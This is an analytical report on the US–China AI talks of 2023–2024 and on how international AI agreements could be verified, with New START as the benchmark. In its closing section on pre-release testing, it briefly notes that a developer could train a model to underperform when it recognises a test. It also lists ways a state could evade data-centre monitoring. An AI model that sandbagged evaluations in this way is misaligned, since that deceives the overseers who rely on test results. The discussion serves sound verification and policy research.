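# The US–China AI statements of 2023–2024 and why none could be verified

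## What the two governments issued and what verification would mean

Between November 2023 and November 2024, the United States and China, the two leading powers in artificial intelligence, agreed to hold government talks about the risks of AI, held them for one day, and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these steps gave either government a way to verify that the other was keeping its word. Rival states have long made promises that can't be verified, and occasionally some that can. Most of the vocabulary for distinguishing the two comes from the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow.

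### The three events

On 15 November 2023 President Joe Biden met President Xi Jinping in Woodside, California. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the two leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through talks between their governments. AI took up one sentence of the long readout, which also covered fentanyl, Taiwan and passenger flights.

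The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. China sent officials from its foreign and science ministries, its economic planning commission, its internet regulator and a Communist Party foreign affairs office, among others. The White House reported an exchange of views on AI safety and risk management but announced no agreement or second meeting.

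Biden and Xi met again in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. The White House said they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

### What a readout is

These accounts are all American. A readout is a summary of a meeting that one government publishes and the other has not signed. Each government writes its own. For example, after Trump and Xi spoke by telephone in February 2026, the US and China published separate readouts.

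The Geneva statement shows how one-sided a readout can be. In it, the White House said the United States had raised concerns over the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). No Chinese official would have signed that. Even when an American readout says "the two leaders" affirmed something together, an American official chose the wording. Two readouts of the same meeting can therefore differ, and neither is more authoritative. If officials later disagree about what their presidents promised, they have no agreed text to consult.

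A readout also doesn't bind a leader's successors. When the US Senate approved a nuclear treaty with Russia in 2010, it declared that any further arms reduction agreement would have to be made as a treaty, which requires the Senate's consent. The Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026) points out that a president can still make a nonbinding political commitment without the Senate. A sentence in a readout is about the weakest such commitment, and the next president can drop it without having to withdraw from an agreement.

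New START, the treaty the Senate was voting on, offers a comparison. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), the United States and Russia signed it in April 2010, the Senate and both houses of the Russian parliament approved it, both countries met its limits by February 2018, and they extended it in February 2021. Those dates span three American presidents, one of whom disliked his predecessor's agreements.

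### The terms

A declaratory statement is a public statement of principle or intent that creates no procedure for checking or enforcing it. It may still be useful, since it can set an expectation or give officials a reason to meet, but it leaves each side to guess what the other is doing.

Monitoring means collecting information about what a party to an agreement is doing. Without it, other states can only guess. Verification means using monitoring, under agreed rules, to judge whether a party is keeping a defined obligation. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, likewise describes verification as a process that uses monitoring to gather information and ends in a judgement about compliance.

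Verification differs from monitoring because it requires a rule to check against. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* observed in 2011 that the United States and Russia would photograph each other's missile bases from space whether or not they had a treaty. The satellites, radars and electronic intercepts that a state uses to monitor another state without its help are called national technical means. A photograph of twelve missiles at a base is intelligence, and it becomes evidence about compliance only once a rule limits how many missiles there may be.

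Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps, such as hotlines or notifications, that reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons. A typical example is the two presidents' agreement at Woodside to resume telephone conversations between their regional military commanders. A hotline may prevent a war that neither side wants, but neither side can use it to verify that the other is keeping a promise.

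The Lima sentence also relates to nuclear command and control, the system of people, procedures, sensors and communications that a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use.

According to UNIDIR, verification detects violations, deters them through the prospect of detection, and lets an honest state demonstrate its honesty. Without a verification system, a government that keeps its promise has no accepted way to prove it.

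Verification does not have to be perfect, and the Congressional Research Service says plainly that no treaty is fully verifiable. Since the 1970s, Washington's working standard has been whether the United States could detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond. Reagan administration officials also wanted to detect smaller violations that were politically damaging, though the two standards sounded much alike in testimony to Congress.

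### Three tests

The Congressional Research Service divides a verification regime into five parts: treaty language, monitoring, data analysis, evaluation of whether the other side has complied, and dispute resolution. For judging a promise between governments, these parts reduce to three questions.

1. Is there a defined obligation?
2. Would a breach leave an observable sign?
3. Is there an agreed procedure for settling doubts?

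Even a binding treaty can fail to define its obligation clearly enough to verify. In the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States and Russia promised to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each on 31 December 2012, but they never agreed on which warheads counted. Each side declared the number it wanted to count, and neither could confirm the other's figure. Since the limit applied only on that final date, neither party could keep or break it during the ten years before. Donald Rumsfeld, then US secretary of defense, saw no need for detailed verification, arguing that neither side had an interest in evading a treaty that codified reductions both had already announced. He may have been right about their intentions in 2002, but the treaty still depended on those intentions, and its legal force did not make the promise checkable.

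Whether a breach can be observed depends partly on physics and partly on what the parties will let each other see. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere because each could locate explosions from outside the other's territory. They left underground tests out of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, partly because they could not agree on how many on-site inspections a ban on them would need.

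An agreed procedure is necessary because evidence of a violation is rarely conclusive. Images can be ambiguous, sources can conflict, and the treaty's wording may not cover the case at hand. Political leaders ultimately have to decide whether the evidence amounts to a violation. They can always raise a concern through ordinary diplomatic channels, but a forum set up in advance gives both sides a place to ask for an explanation before they respond.

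### New START as the yardstick

New START, the New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and Russia, satisfied all three tests for most of its life. It limited each side to 1,550 warheads on deployed launchers, 700 deployed launchers (intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers), and 800 launchers in total, deployed or not. The treaty defined in detail what counted toward each limit. In March 2012, according to the U.S. State Department, the United States declared 1,737 warheads and Russia declared 1,492. The U.S. total was still above the limit, but this was not a breach because neither side had to meet the limit until 2018.

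The treaty relied first on satellites to detect breaches. Each party promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and other "national technical means", and not to use concealment that would impede verification, although ordinary cover at missile bases remained legal. The parties also shared a database in which each side declared the number, type and location of its treaty-limited weapons, gave a serial number for each missile and heavy bomber, and listed how many warheads each missile actually carried. They had to notify each other of changes, including at least 48 hours before a new missile left the factory. By 2012 they had exchanged more than 2,200 notifications.

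Inspectors then checked the declarations on site. The U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) says each side was allowed 18 inspections a year. Up to ten could be at bases with deployed weapons, and up to eight at sites with only non-deployed weapons, such as storage depots and repair facilities. Both countries used all 18 in the first year.

Suppose Russia had declared four warheads on a missile and loaded six. American inspectors arriving at the base on short notice could pick that missile, check its serial number against the database, and count its warheads. The Russians could cover the warheads to hide their design, but they had to cover each one separately, so the inspectors could still count them. Six covers would be a breach. Ten such visits a year were too few to count the whole Russian force, and weren't meant to. They worked because the Russians could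 not know which missile the inspectors would choose.

The treaty set up a Bilateral Consultative Commission to discuss any remaining doubts, and it met twice in the first eleven months. If talks failed, a country could adjust its own forces or, as a last resort, leave the treaty.

Critics found gaps in New START's verification rules. Under the earlier START treaty of 1991, American monitors had kept a permanent post outside the Russian missile plant at Votkinsk and counted missiles as they left. New START dropped this monitoring, along with notifications of mobile missile exercises. Some argued that Russia could add undeclared missiles to its force as units returned from an exercise. American officials replied that Russia was by then building only six or seven missiles a year, and that fifteen years of inspections under START had made a hidden stockpile unlikely.

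The history behind New START also matters to the comparison. The two superpowers relied only on national technical means to verify their 1972 agreements, added a simple data exchange in 1979, and accepted extensive inspections on their own territory only in 1987, with the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. New START came out of nearly four decades of practice between two governments that distrusted each other for most of that time.

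### How New START ended

Russia suspended the verification regime in 2023, while the limits still applied, and the United States fell back on satellites and its other national technical means. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. The limit was still exact, but without inspections or exchanged data, no one could reach a firmer conclusion.

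New START expired on 5 February 2026, and its terms allowed no further extension. In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the numerical limits for another year, without verification. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that President Donald Trump at first called this a good idea, never formally answered, and on the day of expiry called for a new and modernized treaty instead. Russia's foreign minister said a few days later that Moscow would stay within the old limits as long as Washington did. This informal restraint preserves only the numerical limits, and even the promise not to interfere with satellites has lapsed. China, which was never a party to the treaty, said the same month that it would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations at this stage.

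No treaty has replaced it. As of December 2026, the United States was not negotiating arms control with either Russia or China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The three countries do have a joint declaration from a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, in which Trump, Xi and Putin reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

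The declaration was a shared text, which makes it stronger than a readout, but it set no limit that anyone could exceed. Croucher notes in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) that the promised dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

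## Woodside and Geneva, 2023–2024: an agreement to talk and one day of talks

Biden and Xi's promise at Woodside to hold talks on AI also had no date, venue or agenda. From the first day, the two governments described the promise differently, so one has to work out what it was before judging whether they kept it.

### Two accounts of one promise

In the American version, the two governments would hold talks to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety". This short description includes a subject (advanced systems rather than AI in general) and a purpose (making them safer).

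In *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that the two presidents had agreed to strengthen dialogue and cooperation in various areas, including government talks on AI and a working group on counternarcotics. Its long account did not connect AI with risk or safety. It mentioned AI alongside climate change, as an emerging field in which the two countries have common interests, and again in a list of fields for cooperation. According to the ministry, Biden also said that the United States was ready to strengthen cooperation with China on AI, but the White House reported no such offer.

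Washington could point to a published text promising talks about the dangers of AI, and Beijing to one promising talks about AI in general. An American official could therefore reasonably complain that a meeting spent on trade restrictions did not count. A Chinese official could just as reasonably reply that trade restrictions on AI are part of AI policy and that the presidents had agreed to cooperate.

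The Chinese and American accounts of the meeting both already recorded the dispute over technology. According to the Chinese ministry, Xi told Biden that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions seriously hurt China's legitimate interests. According to the White House, Biden told Xi that the United States would keep preventing its advanced technologies from being used against its own security.

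Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, compared the two readouts the day after the summit in Huang, Kardon and Sheehan's *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (2023). He called the agreement a modest result, found the Chinese wording vaguer, and noted that neither side had given details about the form or substance of the talks.

At the same summit, the presidents revived two existing series of military meetings by name and set up a working group on drugs, but they named no body for AI. At his press conference afterwards, Biden gave a third description of the AI promise, saying only that "we're going to get our experts together", according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference* (2023).

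### The pledge that did not appear

For a few days before the summit, the two presidents had seemed as if they might promise much more. *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, by Patrick, Magnier and Wang in the Hong Kong newspaper *South China Morning Post*, cited two unnamed sources and reported that the leaders were "poised to pledge a ban". The ban would have covered AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control and deployment of nuclear warheads.

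Other well-connected observers didn't believe it. Bill Bishop, who writes a newsletter on Chinese politics, said he would be shocked by a pledge. In *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations* (2023), he wrote that he had heard instead about a possible working group on AI, which the Chinese side also wanted to use "to complain about tech controls". The news site Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* (2023) likewise predicted a formal channel with some official participation. Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution told Semafor he doubted that either country would give up autonomous drones, which both had operated for some time, just because AI now powered them. He thought a deal on nuclear systems was more likely.

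Bishop and Semafor were right. The presidents had agreed to talk, and neither government's readout mentioned autonomous weapons or AI in nuclear command.

A ban would have been hard to write in any case. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023) described two of the obstacles. The first was that China defined autonomous weapons very narrowly, counting only systems that have no human oversight and that nobody can shut off once they start. Under that definition, China could sign a ban and still build nearly every autonomous weapon a military might want. The second was that the United States had just failed to get other governments to accept a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons. It had included the commitment in its February 2023 political declaration on the military use of AI, then removed it so that it would not deter states from endorsing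 the rest. Since the United States could not keep the commitment even in a nonbinding text meant largely for friendly governments, it was unlikely to agree on a ban with China in a single afternoon.

The two sides may also have discussed an incident channel at Woodside, a direct line between the two governments for warning each other about serious AI accidents or malfunctions. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed serious about setting one up. It would have been easier to verify than a ban, because either government could test the line by calling the other. But neither government mentioned the channel in its readout, and in May 2026 American officials were still exploring whether to create one.

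### The rules for Geneva

AFP's *US to raise concerns at first China AI talks* (2024) reports that Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing in April 2024 produced an announcement of the talks but no date. American officials briefed reporters shortly before the 14 May meeting and spent much of the briefing on what would not happen.

Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’* (2024) contains the fullest record of it. The officials set out four limits. The talks would not aim at deliverables, meaning results that could be announced. The two sides would not develop a joint statement. The United States would not use the talks to promote technical collaboration or joint research at the frontier. Its technology protection policies, which include the export controls on AI chips, were "not up for negotiation".

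Within those limits the agenda was broad. The two delegations would explain how they regulated AI at home and how they saw the role of international bodies. They would also discuss how each country defined "risk" and "safety", according to the South China Morning Post's *US and China set first high level talks artificial intelligence*. Both countries would have to mean the same thing by "risk" before anyone could write an obligation to reduce AI risk or check compliance with it. When reporters asked whether the United States would seek a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command, an official declined to prejudge the discussion.

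The officials also said openly that the meeting's other purpose was to complain. According to the Reuters report in BusinessLIVE, *US China to discuss AI risks* (2024), one said that China's rapid deployment of AI in civilian, military and security fields often undermined the security of the United States and its allies, and that the talks would let Washington raise this directly. Another said the two countries were competing "to shape the rules of the road", but that some of the rules might suit everyone.

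Without a joint statement, the two delegations could not leave Geneva with an agreed record of what either side had undertaken. By ruling out deliverables, the Americans also ruled out small procedural ones, such as a date for the next meeting. They still expected more meetings, and an official told reporters that the results would influence future rounds, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*.

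### Who went

The two governments later published matching lists of the agencies that took part. China posted its list on the social media account of the foreign ministry's US affairs department, and the website Geopolitechs translated it.

| Delegation | Body | Who led, or what the body does |
|---|---|---|
| United States | White House, National Security Council | Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security (co-chair) |
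| United States | Department of State | Seth Center, acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology (co-chair) |
| United States | Department of Commerce | Administers export controls |
| China | Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Yang Tao, head of the department for North America and Oceania (co-chair) |
| China | Ministry of Science and Technology | Led China's delegation to Britain's AI safety summit in 2023 |
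| China | Cyberspace Administration of China | Took the lead in writing China's AI regulations |
| China | National Development and Reform Commission | Plans the economy |
| China | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Oversees industry, including electronics |
| China | Communist Party, Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission | Coordinates foreign policy under Wang Yi |

The American chairs, Chhabra and Center, both worked on technology, while the Chinese chair, Yang Tao, worked on US affairs. This suggests that Washington treated the meeting mainly as a discussion of AI, and Beijing treated it mainly as part of its relationship with the United States.

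Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, draws a harsher conclusion from the contrast. He writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the United States sent leading technical experts who outlined the gravest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls on AI chips. His description fits the top of the Chinese delegation better than the rest of it, because China also sent officials from its internet regulator and its science ministry, the two agencies that knew most about governing AI. But neither government published the names of the delegates below the chairs, so those agencies may have sent junior staff, or good people who didn't get to speak.

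China may also have put a diplomat in charge to avoid choosing between its internet regulator and its science ministry. Huang and colleagues had warned after Woodside that the two were pushing different approaches to AI, and that China's leaders had sent mixed messages about which would represent the country abroad. Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024) reported, citing American officials, that the foreign ministry and the economic planning commission would lead the Chinese side together, but the Chinese readout lists only Yang as China's chair.

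The United States had said its technology protection policies were not up for negotiation, but its delegation included the Commerce Department, which administers them. Commerce does other work on AI, so its presence was no sign of bad faith, but it meant that the Chinese officials who had come to complain about chips could do so directly to the department responsible.

Neither list includes a defence ministry, so any discussion of military AI took place without the institutions that would have to carry out a promise. The participants were also not senior enough to commit their governments to much, though their rank was suitable for comparing definitions. Center did not hold the rank of ambassador, and RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from a school of international studies in Singapore, described the participants on both sides as mid-level officials.

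### The two Geneva readouts

Keaten and Chan (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, that the two governments published separate accounts the day after the meeting. Geopolitechs wrote that the Chinese account showed very limited consensus and no material outcome. Comparing the two accounts shows how little the sides agreed on, even about the meeting itself.

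The two accounts differ first over the subject of the talks. The White House wrote that the delegations had exchanged perspectives on AI safety and risk management. The Chinese ministry wrote that they had discussed the risks of AI, global governance, and other issues. Geopolitechs translates those other issues as being "of mutual concern", but the Chinese phrase is closer to "of concern to each side", which also covers matters that only one side wanted to raise. The Chinese delegation could bring up export controls under that heading.

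The two texts state similar principles. The White House wanted AI to be "safe, secure, and trustworthy" so that both rich and poor countries could benefit from it. The Chinese ministry wanted it to be beneficial, safe and fair. The texts differ again on where to make the rules. China called for the United Nations to play the leading role, while the White House spoke of building a global consensus and did not mention the UN.

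The American delegation raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation took what Geopolitechs translates as "a stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure. Each government's published account included its own complaint but omitted the other's, and neither recorded a reply. The White House did not name a system or incident involved in the alleged misuse, so China had nothing to explain or correct and outsiders had nothing to investigate.

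The two accounts also end differently. According to the Chinese ministry, both sides recognised that AI brought opportunities as well as risks, and both reaffirmed their commitment to carrying out what the two presidents had agreed in San Francisco (that is, at Woodside). The White House mentioned the Woodside agreement as background but did not report that anyone had reaffirmed it. It said the United States had affirmed the need to keep lines of communication open, and attributed no such view to China. The one joint commitment to come out of Geneva, to carry out the presidents' agreement to hold talks on AI, therefore appears only in China's account.

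By then the American wording of the Woodside promise had also changed. In November 2023 the leaders had affirmed the need to address AI risks through government talks. Before Geneva, the White House wrote that they had noted the need to address the risks and improve safety, leaving talks out of what they had noted. After Geneva, it wrote that they had affirmed the need to convene government experts. The differences are small and probably unintended, but a single government with no reason to mislead anyone had described one commitment in three ways within six months. Lawyers for two hostile governments could produce much larger differences.

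Four people who attended the talks told the Times that the large American delegation arrived in Geneva with high hopes, which the Chinese side quickly dashed by treating the danger of runaway AI as academic and turning the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the paper a milder account. He thought Xi and Wang Yi were sincere in authorising the talks but felt much less urgency than the Americans and saw the talks as a long process. He said Chinese officials found extreme risks, such as loss of control over an AI system, rather abstract and not very relevant to how China was using the technology. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that China was as uninterested in the most advanced AI, or as ignorant of its dangers, as it claimed.

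There is reason for some caution about these accounts. The officials who have spoken under their own names are all American, they spoke two years later, and McGuire was arguing for tighter export controls at the time. No comparable account from a Chinese participant has appeared. The protest about restrictions is well established, since the Chinese ministry itself confirmed it. The claim that Chinese officials dismissed the risks rests only on the American accounts and is somewhat at odds with the Chinese readout, in which both sides acknowledged risks. Perhaps the officials dismissed the more exotic dangers and accepted the ordinary ones, but there is not enough in the published record to tell.

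Some outside observers were more positive about the meeting. RSIS argued that, with relations so tense, meeting at all was a good sign, and that the two sides had set a precedent. The precedent would be useful if a second meeting followed. According to China-US Focus (2024), both governments expressed satisfaction at the chance to exchange views.

### The second round

In the heading of its readout, the Chinese foreign ministry called the talks the "first meeting" of the intergovernmental dialogue on AI, implying that more would follow. The subject came up again in late August 2024, when Sullivan held two days of talks with Wang Yi in Beijing.

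The two governments again issued separate readouts. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote in *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) that the sides had agreed to hold a second round of government talks on AI "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) reported that the two men had discussed progress and next steps on the Woodside commitments, including AI safety and risk, but did not mention a second round. Sullivan did mention one to reporters the next day, when he spoke of "work towards another round", according to the White House's *National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's News Conference in Beijing, China* (2024).

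For once, the Chinese government recorded the firmer commitment, though "at an appropriate time" set no date. The same two days of talks produced a plan for a call between regional military commanders, and Sullivan told reporters without qualification that it would take place. A Chinese journalist then asked him what the administration hoped to achieve with China before leaving office in January. He named drugs and military communication and said there were other issues, but did not mention AI.

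Unofficial talks continued in the meantime, but they did not count as the promised second round of government talks. *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue* (2024), from the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA), describes a video meeting on 7 August 2024. "Track two" means talks between people who do not represent their governments. The participants included a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, former US treasury secretary Larry Summers, and Craig Mundie, a former head of research at Microsoft. Such participants can discuss ideas that officials can't, and may report them to officials afterwards.

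The official second round did not take place before Biden left office in January 2025. When Biden met Xi again in Lima in November 2024, he looked back on a year of progress and said the two countries had brought their experts together to discuss AI risks and safety, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden and President Xi Jinping* (2024). He was accurately describing a single day of talks in May. McGuire, writing shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, calls Geneva the only such dialogue the two governments had held. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review describes a two-year halt in official engagement on AI safety. Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to take up the dialogue, but that they did not seem particularly interested.

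It is impossible to say whether either side broke a promise, because no date was set for the second round. China could maintain that the appropriate time had not come, and the United States could maintain that it had worked towards a round, as Sullivan had said. The public record does not show which government, if either, was stalling.

### The two United Nations resolutions

While the bilateral talks stalled, the two countries cooperated on AI at the UN in New York. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which the United States had drafted. It called for safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. The South China Morning Post (2024) reported that China was one of more than 120 countries that co-sponsored it. In July the Assembly adopted a second resolution, drafted by China and co-sponsored by the United States, on helping developing countries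 build their ability to use AI. Both passed without a vote.

A co-sponsor puts its name to an exact text, and the two governments had worked over the wording. An American official told Breaking Defense that the United States had "negotiated very hard" with China over the March resolution. This produced documents on AI that both governments endorsed word for word, which Woodside and Geneva never did. American and Chinese diplomats who disagree about what their countries supported in March 2024 can check the text.

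But an exact text helps verification only if it contains an exact duty. General Assembly resolutions of this kind make recommendations and do not bind the states that vote for them. Endorsing trustworthy AI does not commit a government to test a particular model, publish a particular result or refrain from any particular use. Both resolutions also excluded military AI. China had separately declined to join the American declaration on military AI, so the two governments could agree most easily on a text that constrained them least.

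The resolutions therefore only partly meet the first of the three tests, because their wording is settled but doesn't define the obligation. It is hard to say what would count as a breach, so there is no sign by which to recognise one. Neither resolution gave the two governments a procedure for raising doubts about each other.

### Checking a promise to talk

The Woodside promise to hold government talks on AI was easier to verify, at least at first. Holding talks is a definite act, and both governments confirmed that the talks took place, giving the same date, city and participating agencies. This was a small example of verification by comparing declarations. If the White House had announced a meeting that China denied, or if China had claimed to send its internet regulator and the Americans had not seen anyone from it, the discrepancy would have come out within a day.

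Beyond that there was little to check, because the presidents had not set how often their officials should meet, who should attend, what they should discuss or what they should do afterwards. One meeting of any length would satisfy the wording. On the third test, the two governments had no agreed procedure for settling doubts. Sullivan and Wang Yi could raise the matter when they happened to meet, as they did in August, but neither had a right to an answer.

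One could object that Geneva should not be faulted for producing nothing to verify, because talks of this sort are a confidence-building measure and not a treaty. Sheehan had in fact advised Washington after Woodside not to aim mainly for formal, binding agreements. He thought that domestic regulation in each country would do more to make AI safe than any agreement the two could sign, and that they should begin by understanding each other's rules and exchanging good practices.

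This point is fair on substance but less convincing on procedure. Understanding another government's rules takes more than a day, and a dialogue that either side can drop without anyone noticing is not much of a confidence-building measure. To fix this, the two governments could easily have published a page or two listing what the dialogue would do over the following year.

If they had issued one in June 2024, it might have set a second meeting for October and a third for the following spring, and named an office on each side to run the dialogue between meetings. It might have given the October meeting one topic, such as what each government requires companies to test before releasing an advanced model. It might also have asked each side for a written summary of its rules by September, along with its definitions of "risk" and "safety", which had already been on the Geneva agenda.

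Such a plan would have made several kinds of failure visible, some to the public and others only to the participants. Everyone could have seen a missed meeting, and also a drop in the delegates' rank if the governments kept publishing who attended. Only the people in the room would have known whether the delegations stuck to the topic, unless both sides agreed on a record of the discussion. The government waiting for a summary would have known if it was late or empty, and so would everyone else if the plan required publication. When October passed without a meeting, one government or the other would have had to explain why, because "at an appropriate time" would no longer have been an answer.

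The plan would also have forced the two sides to argue openly about export controls before the Geneva talks. McGuire now recommends that Washington make clear from the start that any dialogue covers safety alone. Beijing might well have refused an agenda limited to safety, or it might have asked for a separate session on trade or for no plan at all. The Americans would have learned more about China's intentions, and learned it sooner, from any of those replies than from the day in Geneva.

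The ground rules barred deliverables and joint statements, and a jointly agreed plan would have been a deliverable and probably a joint statement as well. The officials who set those limits had assured allies that the dialogue was limited, and they did not want to appear to be bargaining with a rival over technology in an election year. A published timetable also gives each side something to cancel when relations sour. China had shown its displeasure this way by suspending military talks with the United States from August 2022 until the Woodside summit. However, cancelling a meeting at least sends a signal that the other side can understand.

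Even full compliance with such a plan would have shown only that officials were meeting. Either country could have sent the right experts to every session while its laboratories trained any models they chose.

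## What checking a promise on advanced AI risks would require

To learn what those laboratories were training, the two governments would first have needed a promise about training. The Woodside promise to "address the risks of advanced AI systems" doesn't specify anything a government must do or avoid. A government would be addressing the risks if it paid for one safety study. It could also believe it was addressing them by hurrying to build the most powerful model before a less careful rival did. Inspectors could not catch either country breaking the promise, because no action would clearly break it.

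The two sides would therefore have to write an obligation before they could check whether it was being met. They might promise to notify each other of large training runs, to report serious AI incidents, or to test advanced models before release.

### Three candidate obligations

A duty to notify is the easiest to define because it can use a numerical threshold. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, is a rough guide to how capable the model will be, and a developer can estimate it before starting. The governments could agree, for example, to notify each other 30 days before any training run on their territory that is likely to exceed 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). They might argue for months over the number. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for controlling AI by international agreement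 and found four that would forbid training above a set level, which ranged from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. But once the governments had agreed on a number, any given run would be either above or below it.

Monitors would look for thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. To cheat, one side would have to hide the building, or hide the training run inside a building the other side already knew about, perhaps by claiming that the chips were answering customers' questions. More subtly, it could declare one large run as several small ones.

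Incident reports are harder to define and much harder to check. The two sides would have to agree on what makes an incident serious, and each would have to trust the other to report its own. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) write that a government can often confirm that a report is authentic by reproducing the fault, questioning the engineers or comparing the account with its own intelligence. They add that it may be impossible to confirm that every incident has been reported, since the sender would have to show that there had been no others. They point to the World Health Organization's rules on reporting disease outbreaks, which states have not followed consistently in major health emergencies.

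A monitor could watch for the effects of an AI incident outside the laboratory, such as a break-in at another company or the abrupt withdrawal of a product. If the incident had no such effects, a side that wanted to cheat could hide it by not reporting it. An incident channel could carry reports between the two sides, but it would not reveal incidents that either side left unreported.

Testing before release looks more promising, because the other government can see when a model is publicly released. It could ask for the test results and complain if none arrived. It would also want to know that the developer had really run the tests on the model it later released. A cheat could submit a weaker version, or train the model to do badly whenever it recognised a test.

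A cheat could also avoid a duty to test by never releasing the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that checks on public products miss private uses, such as cyber attacks or disinformation. To cover those uses, the duty to test would have to begin when training ends. The monitor would then need to know about every large training run, as it would under a duty to notify. For this reason, most research on verifying AI agreements has focused on the computers used for training.

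### Finding the chips

Anyone can copy data and algorithms onto a drive and carry them across a border, but a cluster of ten thousand AI chips needs a building, a power supply and a cooling plant. The chips also depend on very few suppliers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

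A chip registry takes advantage of this. The factory records each chip's serial number, and every later owner reports when it sells, moves or destroys the chip. Inspectors then ask to see chips that they have picked at random. An owner who can't produce one has some explaining to do. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, made this kind of tracking one of the three parts of an early and detailed design for checking rules on AI training. (Chinchilla is a language model.)

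A registry that began today would miss the chips already sold. Epoch AI, a research group, counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. The US government can't easily fill the gap from its own export records. According to IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, as of July 2026 the agency that administers US export controls was struggling to carry out even its existing checks, largely because of a small budget and outdated technology.

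Each government would also declare its large data centres, listing where they are, how many chips they hold and what the chips are doing. A declaration proves little by itself, but it gives the other side something specific to contradict. Baker and colleagues divide the checking into four questions:

1. Did the declared work really happen as described?
2. Did it obey the rule?
3. Did the declared data centres also do anything undeclared?
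4. Are there data centres that nobody declared?

A rational cheater would exploit whichever of the four questions inspectors were worst at answering, so answering the other three very well would not make up for that weakness.

Satellites help mainly to find undeclared data centres. A site with 10,000 chips comparable to NVIDIA's H100 draws about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat. Removing that heat takes rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd next to a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can manage with air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program for spotting data centres in satellite images that found all those above 10 megawatts in its sample but none of the smaller ones.

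Electricity records can support the images. Offices use less power at night, while data centres draw a steady load around the clock. Cryptocurrency mines and cold stores do too, so a steady load is only a reason to look at a site. A foreign government would need the local utility's help, or a spy, to get the records.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) surveys ten methods and gives ways to defeat those that a state can use without permission. A government could hide a data centre by building it underground, pumping its waste heat into a lake, or putting it inside a power station, where heavy electrical equipment attracts no attention. Because such evasion is possible, Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement and prefer to rely on methods for which they could find a plausible answer to every trick they considered.

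### Finding out what the chips are doing

Inspectors who visit a declared data centre can count the chips, read serial numbers, install cameras and look for hidden rooms. Governments would probably insist on managed access, under which inspectors can confirm an agreed fact while the host hides unrelated secrets. But a chip training a model looks the same as one running a model, so inspectors could not tell from a visit alone whether a large training run had taken place.

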